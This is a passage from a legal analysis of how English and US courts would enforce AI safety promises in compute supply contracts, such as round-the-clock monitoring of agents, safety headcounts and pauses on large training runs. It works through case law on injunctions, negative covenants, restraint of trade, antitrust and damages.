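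South African law treats performance as the promisee's primary right, so the judges thought Igesund could not make the club accept damages instead. He had negotiated as an equal and commanded a high salary, unlike the ordinary servants English courts had in mind. Mould (2010), in *A critical study of the recurring problem of repudiation*, also treats this equal footing as central to the decision. Relations had soured, but only because Igesund had broken the contract. The judges would not refuse an order merely because he might coach badly, since the club could stop paying him if he did.

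However, on 9 October, less than two weeks after the ruling, Santos went back to court to seek an order requiring Igesund to coach during his appeal, which suggests that he had not returned.

The case would help an AI company keep a star researcher under a fixed-term contract, at least in South Africa. It would help the supplier in the model contract much less, because Igesund had made his promise to Santos, whereas a safety researcher has promised the supplier nothing. The judges also distinguished an employee who walks out from one whose employer wrongly dismisses him, so the decision would not force a developer to take back a researcher it had fired.

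### The porters

The rule applies only to work that depends on a particular person. Under an old Illinois decision in the Caselaw Access Project, someone hired for personal skill and trustworthiness cannot send a substitute without the other party's consent. If any qualified worker will do, the service isn't personal, and a company that promised to supply it cannot rely on the rule.

Two English cases about porters in blocks of flats show how courts have treated a promise to fill a post. According to LawTeacher's *Ryan v Mutual Tontine Westminster Chambers* (2019), the leases in *Ryan v Mutual Tontine* (1893) put the building in the charge of a resident porter, who would act as the tenants' servant and be constantly in attendance. The owners gave the job to a cook, who spent several hours a day working at a nearby club. The Court of Appeal refused to order the owners to keep their promise,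 partly because it thought the order would need constant supervision.

In *Posner v Scott-Lewis*, the landlords of Danes Court, a block of flats in London, had promised to employ a resident porter "so far as in the Lessor's power lies". The porter resigned in May 1985 because a nearby block offered better pay. He kept working part-time at Danes Court, for about two hours each morning, and patrolled later in the day. The landlords argued that he still did everything on the lease's list of duties. Mr Justice Mervyn Davies held that they had still broken the promise, because the tenants had bargained for a resident porter and valued "his very presence" as well as his cleaning.

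The judge suspected that *Ryan* was hard to distinguish, but later judges had criticised it, so he felt free to consider three questions: whether he could define clearly enough what the landlords had to do, whether the court would have to supervise them too closely, and whether the landlords would suffer more from an order than the tenants would without one. An order to employ a resident porter within about two months passed all three tests. The porter's flat was still empty, because another judge had barred the landlords from selling it during the case. If the landlords failed to comply "without good cause", the tenants could return to court. The landlords' side had provided a resident porter for 20 years, so the order was no hardship. The judge made the order without a full trial and also ordered an inquiry into damages for the months without a porter.

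Appointing a porter is a result in the sense Lord Hoffmann later used, so the rule on personal service did not prevent an order. Under *Fortescue v Lostwithiel and Fowey Railway Coy* (1894), a small element of personal service does not by itself prevent a court from ordering a party to perform a contract. A developer therefore could not rely on promise 3 to block other orders, and the supplier could still ask for the evaluator's access under promise 5.

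### A person, a post or a number

Suppose the parties are choosing between three versions of promise 3. The first names a researcher, the fictional Dr Malik, and requires the developer to keep her in charge of monitoring. The second requires a full-time head of monitoring with stated qualifications. The third keeps the required headcount of 20.

A court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the promise about Dr Malik. If she wants to leave, no English or American judge will stop her. If the developer dismisses her, an order to take her back would raise all the same concerns about trust and quality. In California, the developer could rely on two parts of section 3390, which bar orders to employ someone and orders to procure the act of a third person.

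A promise to employ a head of monitoring is similar to the promise in *Posner* to employ a porter at Danes Court. A judge could order the developer to appoint a qualified person by 1 June, and could check compliance by reading one employment contract and one set of qualifications. The developer's best defence would be that it had tried and failed to hire someone, since good safety engineers are scarce. The words "without good cause" in *Posner* suggest that an English court would not punish a developer that had advertised at a fair salary and found nobody.

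The headcount requirement isn't personal either, because the supplier doesn't care which 20 engineers the developer employs. But it is harder for a court to order than the single-post requirement, because a developer with 20 engineers on 1 June might have 17 by September. A judge could order the developer to reach 20 by a set date, but would be much less willing to order it to stay there for three years.

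California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also poses a problem for promises to keep a safety post filled or maintain a safety headcount. On its face, each promise falls under the state's rule against ordering a company "to employ another in personal service". The supplier could argue that the rule exists to keep courts from supervising uniquely personal work or reuniting people who have fallen out, and that hiring any qualified stranger involves neither, but a judge might still follow the plain words. California courts have also applied the rule to business deals. In *Rautenberg v. Westland* (1964), the appeal court would not enforce an agreement that called for personal judgment and cooperation between the parties. A supplier could reduce the risk by letting the developer meet the promise through a contract with an outside monitoring firm, since buying a service from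 a company is less obviously employing someone. It could also negotiate for disputes to go to a court outside California.

The estimates below assume a clearly worded promise and a proven breach.

| Form of promise 3 | What a court could order | Chance in England | Chance in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Malik leads monitoring | Nothing that keeps her in the job | Close to none | Close to none |
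| A qualified, full-time head of monitoring | "Appoint one by 1 June" | Good | Poor to fair |
| At least 20 safety engineers | "Employ 20 by 1 June" | Fair | Poor to fair |

OpenAI's statement that cleared staff will be "in the loop" on its Department of War work names no individual and gives no number, so it falls somewhere between a commitment to keep a particular post and a commitment to keep a set number of staff.

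### Key-person clauses and replacements

The supplier may still care who runs the monitoring. Contracts for work that depends on a few experts often deal with this in a key-person clause, which names them and sets out what happens if they go. For Dr Malik it might read:

> Dr Malik will lead Agent monitoring, and the Developer will not move her to other work without the Supplier's consent. If she leaves for any reason, the Developer will appoint a deputy within five business days and a permanent successor within 90 days, each with the qualifications in Exhibit D. The Supplier may object to a successor only on the ground that the person lacks those qualifications. If the parties disagree, the Auditor will decide.

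The clause lets a court order the developer to provide a deputy and a successor. Without it, the effect of Dr Malik's resignation on a promise to employ her for 36 months would be uncertain. The Restatement excuses a promisor if a person necessary for performance dies or becomes unable to work, but resignation is less clear. The developer might be in breach even though it could not make her stay, and the supplier would have to put a monetary value on the difference between Dr Malik and her replacement.

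An unlimited right to reject successors would let the supplier keep the post empty and then complain about the vacancy. A supplier that builds its own models, as SpaceX does, would also gain a say in who runs a competitor's safety work and see the CVs of people it might want to hire. Limiting objections to the written qualifications and sending disputes to an auditor avoids most of these problems. It also keeps the duty outside the rule on personal service, because the developer may use any successor who qualifies.

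A promised headcount needs a replacement deadline because of ordinary staff turnover. Assume that one safety engineer in five leaves each year, independently of the others, and that the developer takes 60 days to fill each vacancy. A promise of 20 engineers at all times, with no period for replacing leavers, would then put a well-run developer with exactly 20 posts in breach about half the time. With 21 posts it would be in breach about 15% of the time, and with 22 posts about 4%. The 60-day period suggested earlier for promise 3 would prevent most of these breaches.

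But engineers may also leave together. Suppose 12 of the 20 resign because they object to the loss of the night shift. Nobody can order them back, and under the 60-day clause the developer has not yet broken promise 3, although it has only eight engineers left to watch all its agents. The contract could set a lower floor with a shorter deadline, say 15 engineers within ten days, and let the developer meet it with staff from an outside firm. The parties could also agree that no large training run will start while the team is below the floor, though that is a promise not to act and raises different questions.

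### A post filled in name only

An order to appoint a head of monitoring fills the job, but it can't make the appointee careful, for the reason Megarry gave about the singer. It also can't make the developer act on her reports, however good they are.

The appointment still has value because a qualified person with access to the systems may notice things nobody asked her to look for, much as a resident porter was there when a tenant needed help. The supplier's problem is showing when the appointment exists only on paper, and the porter cases suggest what evidence to look for.

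The cook in *Ryan* had another job, and the porter in *Posner* was apparently taking pay from two employers for the same hours. An engineer titled "head of monitoring" who also manages a product launch is in a similar position. Her calendar, her work records and the monitoring system's logs would show this better than her employment contract. The logs record whether she has an account, when she last used it and how many alerts she opened.

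Logged hours are a useful measure for a whole team. Twenty engineers who work 40 hours a week and spend 80% of that time on safety should log 640 hours a week between them. A total of 200 would be the work of about six such engineers. If agents ran all week, that total would also prove a breach of the stronger version of promise 1, because keeping two monitors on duty around the clock takes 336 hours.

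The developer might instead leave a post empty and claim to be looking. The tenants in *Posner* faced this. One of them swore that a landlord had claimed to have interviewed 11 applicants, then admitted to interviewing none. The landlord said that an agency had advertised the job and that none of the 11 people interviewed was suitable. Mervyn Davies J did not need to decide who was right. The tenants had also placed their own advertisement, which drew 20 applications. The supplier could similarly pay a recruiter to find out how many qualified people would take the job at the salary on offer. If the developer was offering half of what its competitors pay, that would be strong evidence that it did not want to fill the post.

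## Are promises not to act easier to enforce than promises to act?

English judges enforce promises not to act much more readily than promises to act, so lawyers can strengthen some safety duties just by rewording them. For example, if 12 safety engineers resign, no court will order them back to work, but a court may well enforce their employer's promise not to start a large training run until it replaces them. Rewording helps less in the United States, and judges everywhere watch for bans that are in effect orders to perform.

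### The English starting point

In *Doherty v Allman* (1878), a landlord tried to stop a tenant from converting old buildings to a new use. One of the two leases ran for 999 years, and neither contained a promise not to change the use, so the landlord lost. Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, said that if the tenant had made such a promise, a court would have had "no discretion to exercise". It would have ordered the tenant to keep the promise, without weighing the parties' convenience or asking how much harm the breach did.

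Judges still follow that approach, though they have discretion to refuse an injunction. In the High Court case *Priyanka Shipping Ltd v Glory Bulk Carriers PTE Limited* (2019), a company sold a cargo ship on the buyer's promise to scrap it and not to trade it further. The seller's group operated similar ships and wanted fewer of them competing for cargo. Scrap prices then fell, freight rates rose, and the buyer hired the ship out to carry coal, agreeing a third voyage the day before the trial. The buyer argued that the seller had no measurable financial interest in stopping it. The judge, David Edwards QC, held that a party enforcing a promise not to act need not prove that it would suffer damage. The party that made the promise has to show that an injunction would be oppressive or unconscionable, and inconvenience or hardship is not enough. He granted the injunction.

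This removes the supplier's biggest difficulty in the model contract, which is that most safety lapses cost it nothing.

Lord Justice Males explained the reason for the rule in the Court of Appeal's *Derma Med Ltd v Ally* (2024). A doctor known for his Botox treatments had sold his business for more than £10 million and promised not to compete with it for two years, but there was strong evidence that he was diverting patients to himself. One judge granted a temporary injunction. A second judge later lifted it and refused a new one, partly because the doctor was rich enough to pay damages. The Court of Appeal granted a new injunction, partly because the buyer would struggle to prove which patients it had lost because of him. Males said the more fundamental reason was that the buyer had bargained for a period free of competition, not for an uncertain claim to money.

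A court can also grant an injunction very quickly. The jockey Kieren Fallon had promised to ride the horse Native Khan when asked, and not to ride against it. In 2011 he decided to ride another horse in the Epsom Derby, and the Court of Appeal stopped him on the day of the race. 5RB's *Araci v Fallon* reports that a court needs "special circumstances" to refuse an injunction against a clear breach of a promise not to act, such as a restraint of trade contrary to public policy. Fallon's contract also fixed a sum payable on breach, and he argued that this showed money was enough. According to The In-House Lawyer's *Araci v Fallon*, the court replied that the sum was for less serious breaches, and for his duty to ride Native Khan rather than the duty not to ride a rival. A supplier that wants both fixed payments and injunctions should say so in the contract rather than leave it to a judge.

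### A stricter American test

In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent. The appeal court ordered an injunction under what it called a general rule that courts grant them except in exceptional circumstances, which is close to the English approach to negative covenants. The US Supreme Court rejected the rule. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C*, a claimant must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money is inadequate, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

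*eBay* was a patent case, but many federal judges now apply its four factors to contracts as well. Holte quotes a casebook by Douglas Laycock, who counted more than 4,100 citations to *eBay* in its first four years. Courts used to presume irreparable injury in intellectual property cases because damages are hard to measure, and Laycock found them split on whether they still could. State courts can follow their own rules, and the Restatement supports injunctions against breach of a promise not to act, though courts applying it still consider whether damages would be adequate.

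For promise 4, the ban on large training runs before the evaluator reports, the first factor, irreparable harm, is the difficult one. The supplier must show an injury of its own, and starting a training run without a report causes no immediate injury to anyone. Its best evidence would be the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow if a dangerous model came out of its data centre. The public interest factor should help the supplier. In Delaware, an irreparable-harm clause may settle the first factor, so American suppliers need such a clause more than English suppliers do.

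### The opera singer

*Lumley v Wagner* (1852) shows both the power and the limits of a negative covenant. Johanna Wagner, a German opera singer, agreed to sing at Her Majesty's Theatre in London two nights a week for three months from 1 April. She also promised the manager, Benjamin Lumley, not to use her talents anywhere else without his permission. Frederick Gye, who ran the rival opera house at Covent Garden, offered her more money, and she agreed to sing for him. Lumley sued. Sir James Parker ordered her not to perform elsewhere, and she appealed.

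Wagner's lawyers argued that the order was mischievous, because it kept her off every other stage when no court could make her sing on Lumley's. Lord St Leonards, the Lord Chancellor, agreed that he could not make her sing, but thought she had no cause for complaint if he held her to her promise not to sing elsewhere. He admitted that the order might "possibly cause her to fulfil her engagement", but wrote, "I disclaim doing indirectly what I cannot do directly."

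Those two remarks are hard to reconcile, and much of the later case law is about how much pressure an injunction may put on the person it binds. The injunction kept Wagner from singing for Lumley's rival, but by most accounts she did not sing for Lumley that season either.

### When a ban leaves no real choice

*Whitwood Chemical v Hardman* (1891) limited Lumley's method. A chemist had agreed to manage a company's works for ten years and give it all his time, then planned to work for a competitor. His contract did not expressly ban this. Lord Justice Lindley pointed out that any promise to do something can be restated as a promise not to do the opposite, so a court that enforced implied bans freely would end up compelling people to work. The court refused an injunction. According to the summary in *Lady Navigation Inc v Lauritzencool Ab and Another*, it saw that under one "the man must either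 be idle, or specifically perform the agreement".

An express ban is not automatically enforceable. In *Warner Brothers v Nelson* (1936), the film star Bette Davis, sued under her married name, had promised the studio not to act for anyone else, then went to Britain to make films for another company. Davis argued that her promise was negative in form but in substance required her to work for Warner. Mr Justice Branson agreed that he could not leave her to choose between working for Warner and not working at all. But he thought she could earn a living in some other way, though for less money, and barred her from acting for others in England for up to three years. She went back to Hollywood and made Warner's films.

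The judge in *Page One Records v Britton* (1967) was less willing to assume that the defendants had a choice. The manager of a pop group, the Troggs, wanted an injunction to stop them from hiring another manager. The judge refused because the band couldn't work without a manager, so an injunction would have forced them to take back a man they no longer trusted.

*Warren v Mendy* (1989) took the same view of a young boxer whose manager sued the man who was replacing him. The appeal court reasoned, in a passage quoted by the High Court in *Lauritzencool Ab v Lady Navigation Inc* (2004), that a boxer has to keep fighting to keep his skill and his income, so a ban on fighting under anyone else may effectively bind him to the old manager. It said judges should look realistically at how the person would respond, infer compulsion more readily the longer the ban lasts, and be slower to grant an injunction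 where the person has genuinely lost trust in the other side. Branson's idea that Davis could do something else would probably not persuade a judge now.

### Two refrigerated ships

Companies get less protection, as the *LauritzenCool* litigation shows. The owner of two modern refrigerated ships had hired them until 2010 to Lauritzen, which ran them in a pool with other companies' ships. The owner fell out with Lauritzen and announced that it would withdraw the ships at the end of 2004. English courts do not order specific performance of a time charter, the hire of a ship and its crew for a period, because it is a contract for services. Lauritzen therefore asked for three bans, to last until arbitrators had decided the dispute:

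- The owner must not take any step preventing performance of the charters.
- It must not use the ships in a way inconsistent with the charters.
- It must not hire them to anyone else for the charter period.

Mr Justice Cooke granted only the last two orders. Steamship Mutual's *Restrictive Injunctions v Specific Performance* (2010) explains that the first would have amounted to specific performance "dressed in negative language". The owner could obey the other two by leaving the ships idle, although nobody expected it to.

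The owner compared itself to the boxer. Cooke J replied that the case involved independent companies and "the employment of no named individuals", with no talent to maintain. He added that the ships were still trading normally despite the dispute. The Court of Appeal agreed. It was prepared to assume that performing the charters was the owner's only realistic commercial course, but held that this did not in principle prevent an injunction.

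An AI developer is much more like the shipowner than the boxer. A judge could therefore order it not to do something, even if the order would in practice lead it to resume its safety work. However, the *LauritzenCool* order was temporary, and a judge might examine a permanent one more closely.

### Promise 4 in court

No court appears to have ruled on a promise like promise 4, but it has the features English judges look for. The developer can comply by waiting, and while it waits it can still train smaller models and sell the ones it has. A clause built to survive a hearing might read:

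> The Developer will not start or continue a Large Training Run on the Cluster, or use a model produced by one, until the Evaluator has reported on the Developer's most capable existing model. A Large Training Run is one that uses, or is planned to use, more than 20 million chip-hours. Runs that build on each other's saved results count as one.

A numerical limit, such as 20 million chip-hours, matters because an injunction must state exactly what the defendant may not do. In *Derma Med*, Males LJ criticised an order that protected information "including but not limited to" a list, since the doctor could not know everything it covered and would face contempt if he guessed wrong. An order against "dangerous" training runs would have the same defect. The supplier can also count chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses 20 million in 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

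The words "or continue" and "or use" cover a developer that acts before a court can stop it. In *Jaggard v Sawyer* (1995), which Edwards discussed in *Priyanka*, a couple built a house on land that a covenant reserved for a garden. A neighbour threatened to seek an injunction but sued only when the building was well advanced. The house was finished by the trial, and the court awarded damages instead of an injunction. Likewise, a ban on starting a training run is useless once the run is complete. Judges take a harder line with defendants who rush to finish before the hearing, as the shipbuyer arguably did with its third coal voyage.

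The developer's best defence in England would be oppression. Mr Justice Colman, in a summary that later courts have adopted, allowed for cases where an injunction would cause the promisor such hardship that it would be unconscionable to grant one to a claimant that cannot prove any damage. The supplier, which probably can't prove any, can answer that the developer could end the hardship by admitting the evaluator, but that works only if the evaluator then does its job. If the evaluator goes bankrupt or takes a year, the developer is paying 100 million dollars a month for a cluster it can't use for its main purpose, through no fault of its own. The contract should therefore set a deadline, perhaps 45 days after the evaluator gets full access, and name a replacement.

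A supplier seeking an order before trial also takes a financial risk. English judges normally require the claimant to promise to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. Lauritzen's parent company gave such an undertaking, and American federal courts usually ask for security. If a two-month halt cost the developer 150 million dollars and the supplier then lost at trial, the supplier might have to pay that sum for a halt that mostly protected other people.

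Promise 4 also requires only that the evaluator issue a report, so even one saying that the existing model can design a pathogen would satisfy it. If the supplier wants more than a report, the ban has to last until the evaluator certifies that the model lacks a listed set of abilities. That gives the evaluator something close to a veto and strengthens the oppression argument.

### Rewriting promises 1 and 3 as bans

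Promise 1, to monitor AI agents round the clock, is the promise a court is least likely to order the developer to perform. The obvious rewrite, "The Developer will not fail to monitor its Agents", gains nothing. The developer could obey it only by monitoring, so it has the same fault as Lauritzen's first draft order. A better version bans something else while monitoring is down:

> The Developer will not run Agents on the Cluster while fewer than two trained monitors are on duty. If the number falls below two, the Developer will shut down all Agents within 30 minutes by the procedure in Exhibit C.

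The developer can comply by stopping its agents. If agents are most of its business, though, it will in practice hire monitors, and its lawyers would argue that the order is disguised compulsion. In England, the answer to that argument is *LauritzenCool*. The order would bind a company without naming any individual, and the developer could still choose who does the monitoring or whether to run agents at all.

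Conditional bans work better for safety obligations than for keeping shops open. The ban on other uses was worthless to the Sheffield landlord because the tenant could obey it by leaving the shop empty, which was the harm the landlord complained of. A supplier that bans running agents without monitoring gets what it wanted whether the developer monitors its agents or switches them off, since agents that are switched off don't need monitoring.

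The ban also weakens one of Lord Hoffmann's objections in that case, that a promisee could sell its consent for far more than its loss. If restoring the night shift costs 1 million dollars a month, the developer will never pay much more than that for a waiver, even if stopping its agents would cost it 200 million. Promise 4 is more open to this abuse because the developer cannot comply by spending more money if the evaluator won't report.

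His worry about repeated hearings remains, because the parties could still argue over whether a monitor who was asleep was "on duty". That is a reason to have the question settled from the logs or by an independent expert. A judge may also refuse to stop every agent at once if hospitals or banks depend on some of them, so the contract could exempt a short list of services, or ban only new deployments for the first 24 hours.

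Promise 3, the headcount of 20 safety engineers, becomes "The Developer will not start a Large Training Run while it employs fewer than 15 Safety Engineers." This compels nobody to work, and the developer can hire anyone qualified. A clause banning large runs unless the fictional Dr Malik leads the monitoring team would be different. A developer that had lost confidence in her would have to keep her or give up its next model, much as the Troggs would have had to keep their manager. Dr Malik could also halt the company's large runs by resigning.

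California's Civil Code generally bars an injunction against breaking a contract that a court would not specifically enforce. A developer there would argue that promises 1 and 3 are unenforceable promises to employ people, and that the ban would enforce them indirectly. The supplier would reply that the ban is a separate promise, which a court can enforce without ordering anyone to hire. The supplier's argument seems better, but the supplier should put the ban in its own clause, separate from the staffing duty.

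The following estimates assume a proven breach and clear definitions.

| Wording | How the developer could comply without doing the safety work | Chance of an injunction in England | In an American federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will not fail to monitor agents | It could not | Poor | Poor |
| Will not run agents while fewer than two monitors are on duty | Stop the agents | Fair to good | Fair |
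| Will not start a large run with fewer than 15 safety engineers | Train smaller models | Good | Fair |
| Will not start a large run unless Dr Malik leads monitoring | Train smaller models | Poor to fair | Poor |
| Will not start a large run until the evaluator reports | Train smaller models | Good | Fair |

This method does not help a supplier that wants the work itself. If the developer promised to spend 10% of its research compute on safety, a ban on other work would pressure it, but stopping everything would produce no safety research.

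### Restraint of trade

Courts will not enforce some bans, however clearly the parties wrote them. The oldest English limit is the doctrine of restraint of trade, which mostly concerns promises not to compete or not to deal with others. In a 2020 Supreme Court judgment reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Uses & Works*, Lord Wilson says that a covenant within the doctrine is unenforceable unless it is reasonable. In that case, a shopping-centre owner had promised not to let space to a large rival of its main tenant. The promise fell outside the doctrine because such promises had long been a normal part of property deals. Bans on training AI models have no comparable history, so a developer could at least argue that the doctrine applies.

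The promise's length and breadth would then matter. In *Esso v Harper's Garage* (1968), the House of Lords upheld a promise to sell only Esso's petrol for about four and a half years but struck down one lasting 21 years. Promise 4 lasts at most 36 months and ends when a report arrives, and the supplier has an obvious interest in what happens in its own building. A ban on large training runs anywhere in the world would be much harder to defend. Such a ban would also look suspicious if the supplier built models itself, as SpaceX does, because it would limit a competitor's products in places where the supplier bears none of the risk.

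Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. Read literally, it would void promise 4, but the state's Supreme Court read it more narrowly for deals between companies in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020). Ixchel and a partner, Forward, were developing a drug for a nervous-system disease. Forward then settled a patent dispute with Biogen and agreed to stop work on drugs of that type. Ixchel argued that the settlement was void under section 16600. The court held that business restraints outside employment are subject to a rule of reason, meaning a judge weighs their purpose and their effect on competition.

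Promise 4 has a good chance of passing that test. But the section is still close to absolute for employees, so a supplier can't protect promise 3 by having the developer make its Californian safety engineers agree not to join a competitor.

### When several companies agree to the same ban

A developer might accept promise 4 only if its competitors accept it too, since otherwise it would wait for an evaluator while they trained. That condition creates the largest legal risk in this area. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, but they condemn some kinds "per se", including agreements between competitors to restrict output.

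Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies this to four versions of the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed for models that fail tests for dangerous abilities.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself | Little, because there is no agreement |
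| Pausing agreement | Developers contract with each other to pause | Considerable, with a danger of per se condemnation |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts with the same auditor and pauses if any developer's model fails | May still work like a joint limit on output, but objective tests by an independent auditor could support the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator requires the pause | None for complying |

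Promise 4 on its own is fairly safe. It binds only a supplier and its customer, and it is triggered by a report on the customer's own model, so one developer's failure does not stop another's work. The risk grows if the supplier puts the same clause in every customer's contract and assures each of them that the others have signed. A court could then infer an agreement among the developers, coordinated through the supplier. Suppliers that agreed with one another to refuse chips to any developer without an evaluator would risk a claim that they had organised a boycott. A supplier should set its terms independently and avoid discussing them with competitors.

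Felstead notes that private companies as well as government agencies can bring antitrust cases, and that fear of such a case may deter cooperation even where the legal worry is unfounded. A developer that regrets its promise might also use competition law to try to escape it. The owner in *LauritzenCool* did this, complaining to the European Commission that the shipping pool was an unlawful cartel. The judge expected an investigation to take 16 to 20 months and granted the injunction anyway.

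### Chips that change hands

Suppliers can also restrict the use of chips that they sell rather than rent out. The contract binds the first buyer, but chips last for years and often change owners.

American patent law won't help the seller enforce the promise against later owners. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and not pass them on. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them, and Lexmark sued one of these companies, Impression Products, for patent infringement. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that selling a product ends the seller's patent rights in it, whatever restrictions the buyer has accepted. Lexmark could enforce the promise against the customers who had made it, but it had no patent claim against the refillers.

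A chip seller that bans training runs without an evaluator would be in the same position. If the first buyer broke no promise and resold the chips to a company that had promised nothing, the seller would have no contract with the new owner. The seller could require each buyer to get the same promise from the next, but a single sale without it would break the chain of promises. The buyer in *Priyanka* similarly argued that if it sold its ship for scrap and the new owner decided to trade the ship, the original seller could do nothing.

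English law has an exception for ships, though its limits are unclear. In *Lord Strathcona v Dominion Coal* (1926), a company bought a steamship knowing that it was on charter. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from the British Empire, ordered the new owner not to use the ship inconsistently with the charter. A later English judge thought that decision was wrong, and it can't be relied on to extend to computer chips.

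A supplier that keeps ownership of its chips and rents out time on them avoids most of the problem, because there is no sale and a subtenant needs the supplier's permission to use them. This is a reason to put safety terms in compute contracts rather than in chip sales. Technical locks on the chips are another possibility.

### Outsiders who help to break the promise

After stopping Johanna Wagner from singing at Covent Garden, Lumley sued Gye, who had made him no promise, for luring her away. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), the judges held that a person who knowingly and maliciously induces someone to break a contract can be liable for the resulting loss. "Maliciously" now means little more than intentionally. The outsider must know of the contract, intend its breach and bring one about. Gye won when the facts went to a jury, apparently because he had honestly believed that Wagner was no longer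 bound.

The modern equivalent of Gye might be a rival compute supplier. Suppose the developer has promised its first supplier not to start a large run on any cluster until the evaluator reports, and the rival offers it 100,000 chips for that run. If the rival has read the clause, the first supplier can sue both the rival and the developer and ask for an injunction against each. If the clause covers only the first supplier's cluster, the developer can train elsewhere without breaking its promise, so the rival has not induced a breach.

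AI supply contracts are mostly confidential, and a rival cannot easily intend the breach of a contract it has never seen. The parties could agree in advance that either may disclose the safety clauses, so that the supplier can send them to the rival with a warning. The rival would then find it hard to claim an honest mistake, though it might still obtain legal advice that the ban was an unlawful restraint of trade.

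Hiring away the developer's safety engineers is usually lawful, even if it leaves the developer in breach of promise 3, because at-will engineers can leave without breaking a contract. In *Ixchel*, the California court held that interfering with a contract that either side may end at will is wrongful only if the outsider does something independently unlawful, such as fraud. The same reasoning would probably protect a company that persuaded Anthropic to give SpaceX its 90 days' notice, because Anthropic would be using its contractual right.

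## How much money can the other party recover for a breached safety duty?

An injunction is of little use once a lapse is over. If the supplier in the model contract learns in August that nobody watched the developer's agents from January to June, a court cannot order the developer to go back and monitor them, so the supplier can only claim money.

The following example is invented. The developer stops monitoring its agents for six months, which saves it 3 million dollars a month, or 18 million in all. The agents cause no incidents. The supplier can prove a loss of 1 million dollars, which it spent investigating the lapse and reassuring its other customers. If the two companies had negotiated beforehand, 5 million dollars would have been a fair price for releasing the developer from monitoring for those months.

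### Proving a loss

In the UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018), Lord Reed set out the ordinary English rule. A claimant has to show that the breach left it worse off than performance would have. If its interest in the contract is purely economic and it can't show any economic loss, it gets only nominal damages, a token sum. In the example, the supplier recovers 1 million dollars and the developer keeps the other 17 million it saved.

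American courts start from the same principle. In a Louisiana case from 1891, New Orleans had paid an association to run its fire service. The city later found that the association had kept fewer men and horses and less hose than it had promised, and sued for the money the association had saved. The city lost because it couldn't show that any fire had done more damage as a result.

A claimant that has suffered a loss doesn't need to prove its exact amount. Lord Reed said that the law tolerates imprecision where a loss is hard to measure, and Lord Sumption said in the same case that courts often award the value of a lost chance of business. Suppose a customer worth 40 million dollars in profit left the data centre, and the evidence suggested a 10% chance that it would have stayed if the developer had kept monitoring. The supplier might recover 4 million dollars for the lost chance of keeping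 that customer.

A much larger claim is possible only if something goes wrong. If an agent attacked a hospital and the hospital sued the supplier, the supplier could try to pass the cost on to the developer. The developer would probably reply that this loss was too remote, since English law compensates only for losses that both sides could have seen as not unlikely when they signed. The contract can weaken this argument by naming attacks on outsiders as a risk the monitoring is meant to prevent.

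### Caps and exclusions

Many commercial contracts cap the damages a promisee can recover, even for losses it can prove, or exclude a type of loss altogether, often lost profits. A cap of 50 million dollars would make no difference in the example, because the supplier's loss is only 1 million. But if a disaster left the supplier owing the hospital 400 million dollars, the supplier would bear 350 million itself, and the developer would know this when deciding whether to keep paying its monitors.

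English courts generally enforce clear limits on liability in contracts between companies, even after a serious breach. In *Photo Production v Securicor* (1980), a Securicor patrolman lit a fire in the factory he was guarding, which burned down. The House of Lords held that an exclusion clause protected Securicor from liability.

New York law is stricter and won't let a party limit its liability for gross negligence, which is reckless disregard for the other side's rights. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company that monitored fire alarms had disregarded signals from a Manhattan skyscraper. The state's highest court held that the company's liability limits would not protect it if a jury found gross negligence.

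However, a developer that drops monitoring to save money may still keep the benefit of a cap in New York. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software company had abandoned a project that it no longer thought worth completing. The contract lifted its liability limits for "willful acts", but the same court read that phrase as covering a party that set out to harm the other, not one acting in its own economic interest. The CoreWeave agreement, which is under New York law, lifts its caps for wilful misconduct, so a party that cut its security spending could try the same argument. It would be safer to describe the conduct:

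> The caps in this agreement do not apply to any loss caused by a reduction in monitoring below the standard in Exhibit C, if an officer of the Developer approved or knew of the reduction.

### The price of permission

A court can sometimes award the fee the promisee could have charged to release the promisor from its promise. English lawyers call this negotiating damages. In the example, the supplier would recover 5 million dollars this way instead of 1 million.

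The idea comes from *Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes* (1974). A developer had built houses on land in breach of a covenant that required approval of the layout. The estate that held the covenant had lost no value, and the judge didn't want to order the demolition of the houses. He instead awarded 5% of the builder's profit, as a reasonable price for relaxing the covenant. (Five per cent of the AI developer's saving would be only 0.9 million dollars, less than the supplier's proven loss, so this remedy isn't always generous.)

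The Supreme Court's decision in *One Step* limited when a party can recover a notional release fee. Karen Morris-Garner had sold her half of One Step, a business that supported young people leaving care, for £3.15 million, and promised not to compete with it for three years. She and her co-defendant began competing within months, and in 2010 they sold the rival business for £12.8 million. One Step's expert put its loss at between £3.4 million and £4.6 million. The trial judge let One Step claim a notional release fee instead, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and sent the case back for a judge to measure One Step's actual loss.

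Lord Reed held that a release fee is the right measure only where the breach deprives the claimant of a valuable asset that the contract created or protected, such as a right to control land, intellectual property or confidential information. He explained an earlier case about Jimi Hendrix's recordings this way. Hendrix's estate had no evidence of financial loss, but it had the right to stop another company from licensing certain recordings, and that right had a price. It didn't matter that the breach was deliberate or that the loss was hard to prove.

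A right to have somebody else's agents monitored does not fit this list well. The developer could use the remedy more easily than the supplier. If the supplier secretly copied the developer's model from the supplier's data centre, the developer would lose control of valuable confidential information, even if it lost no sales.

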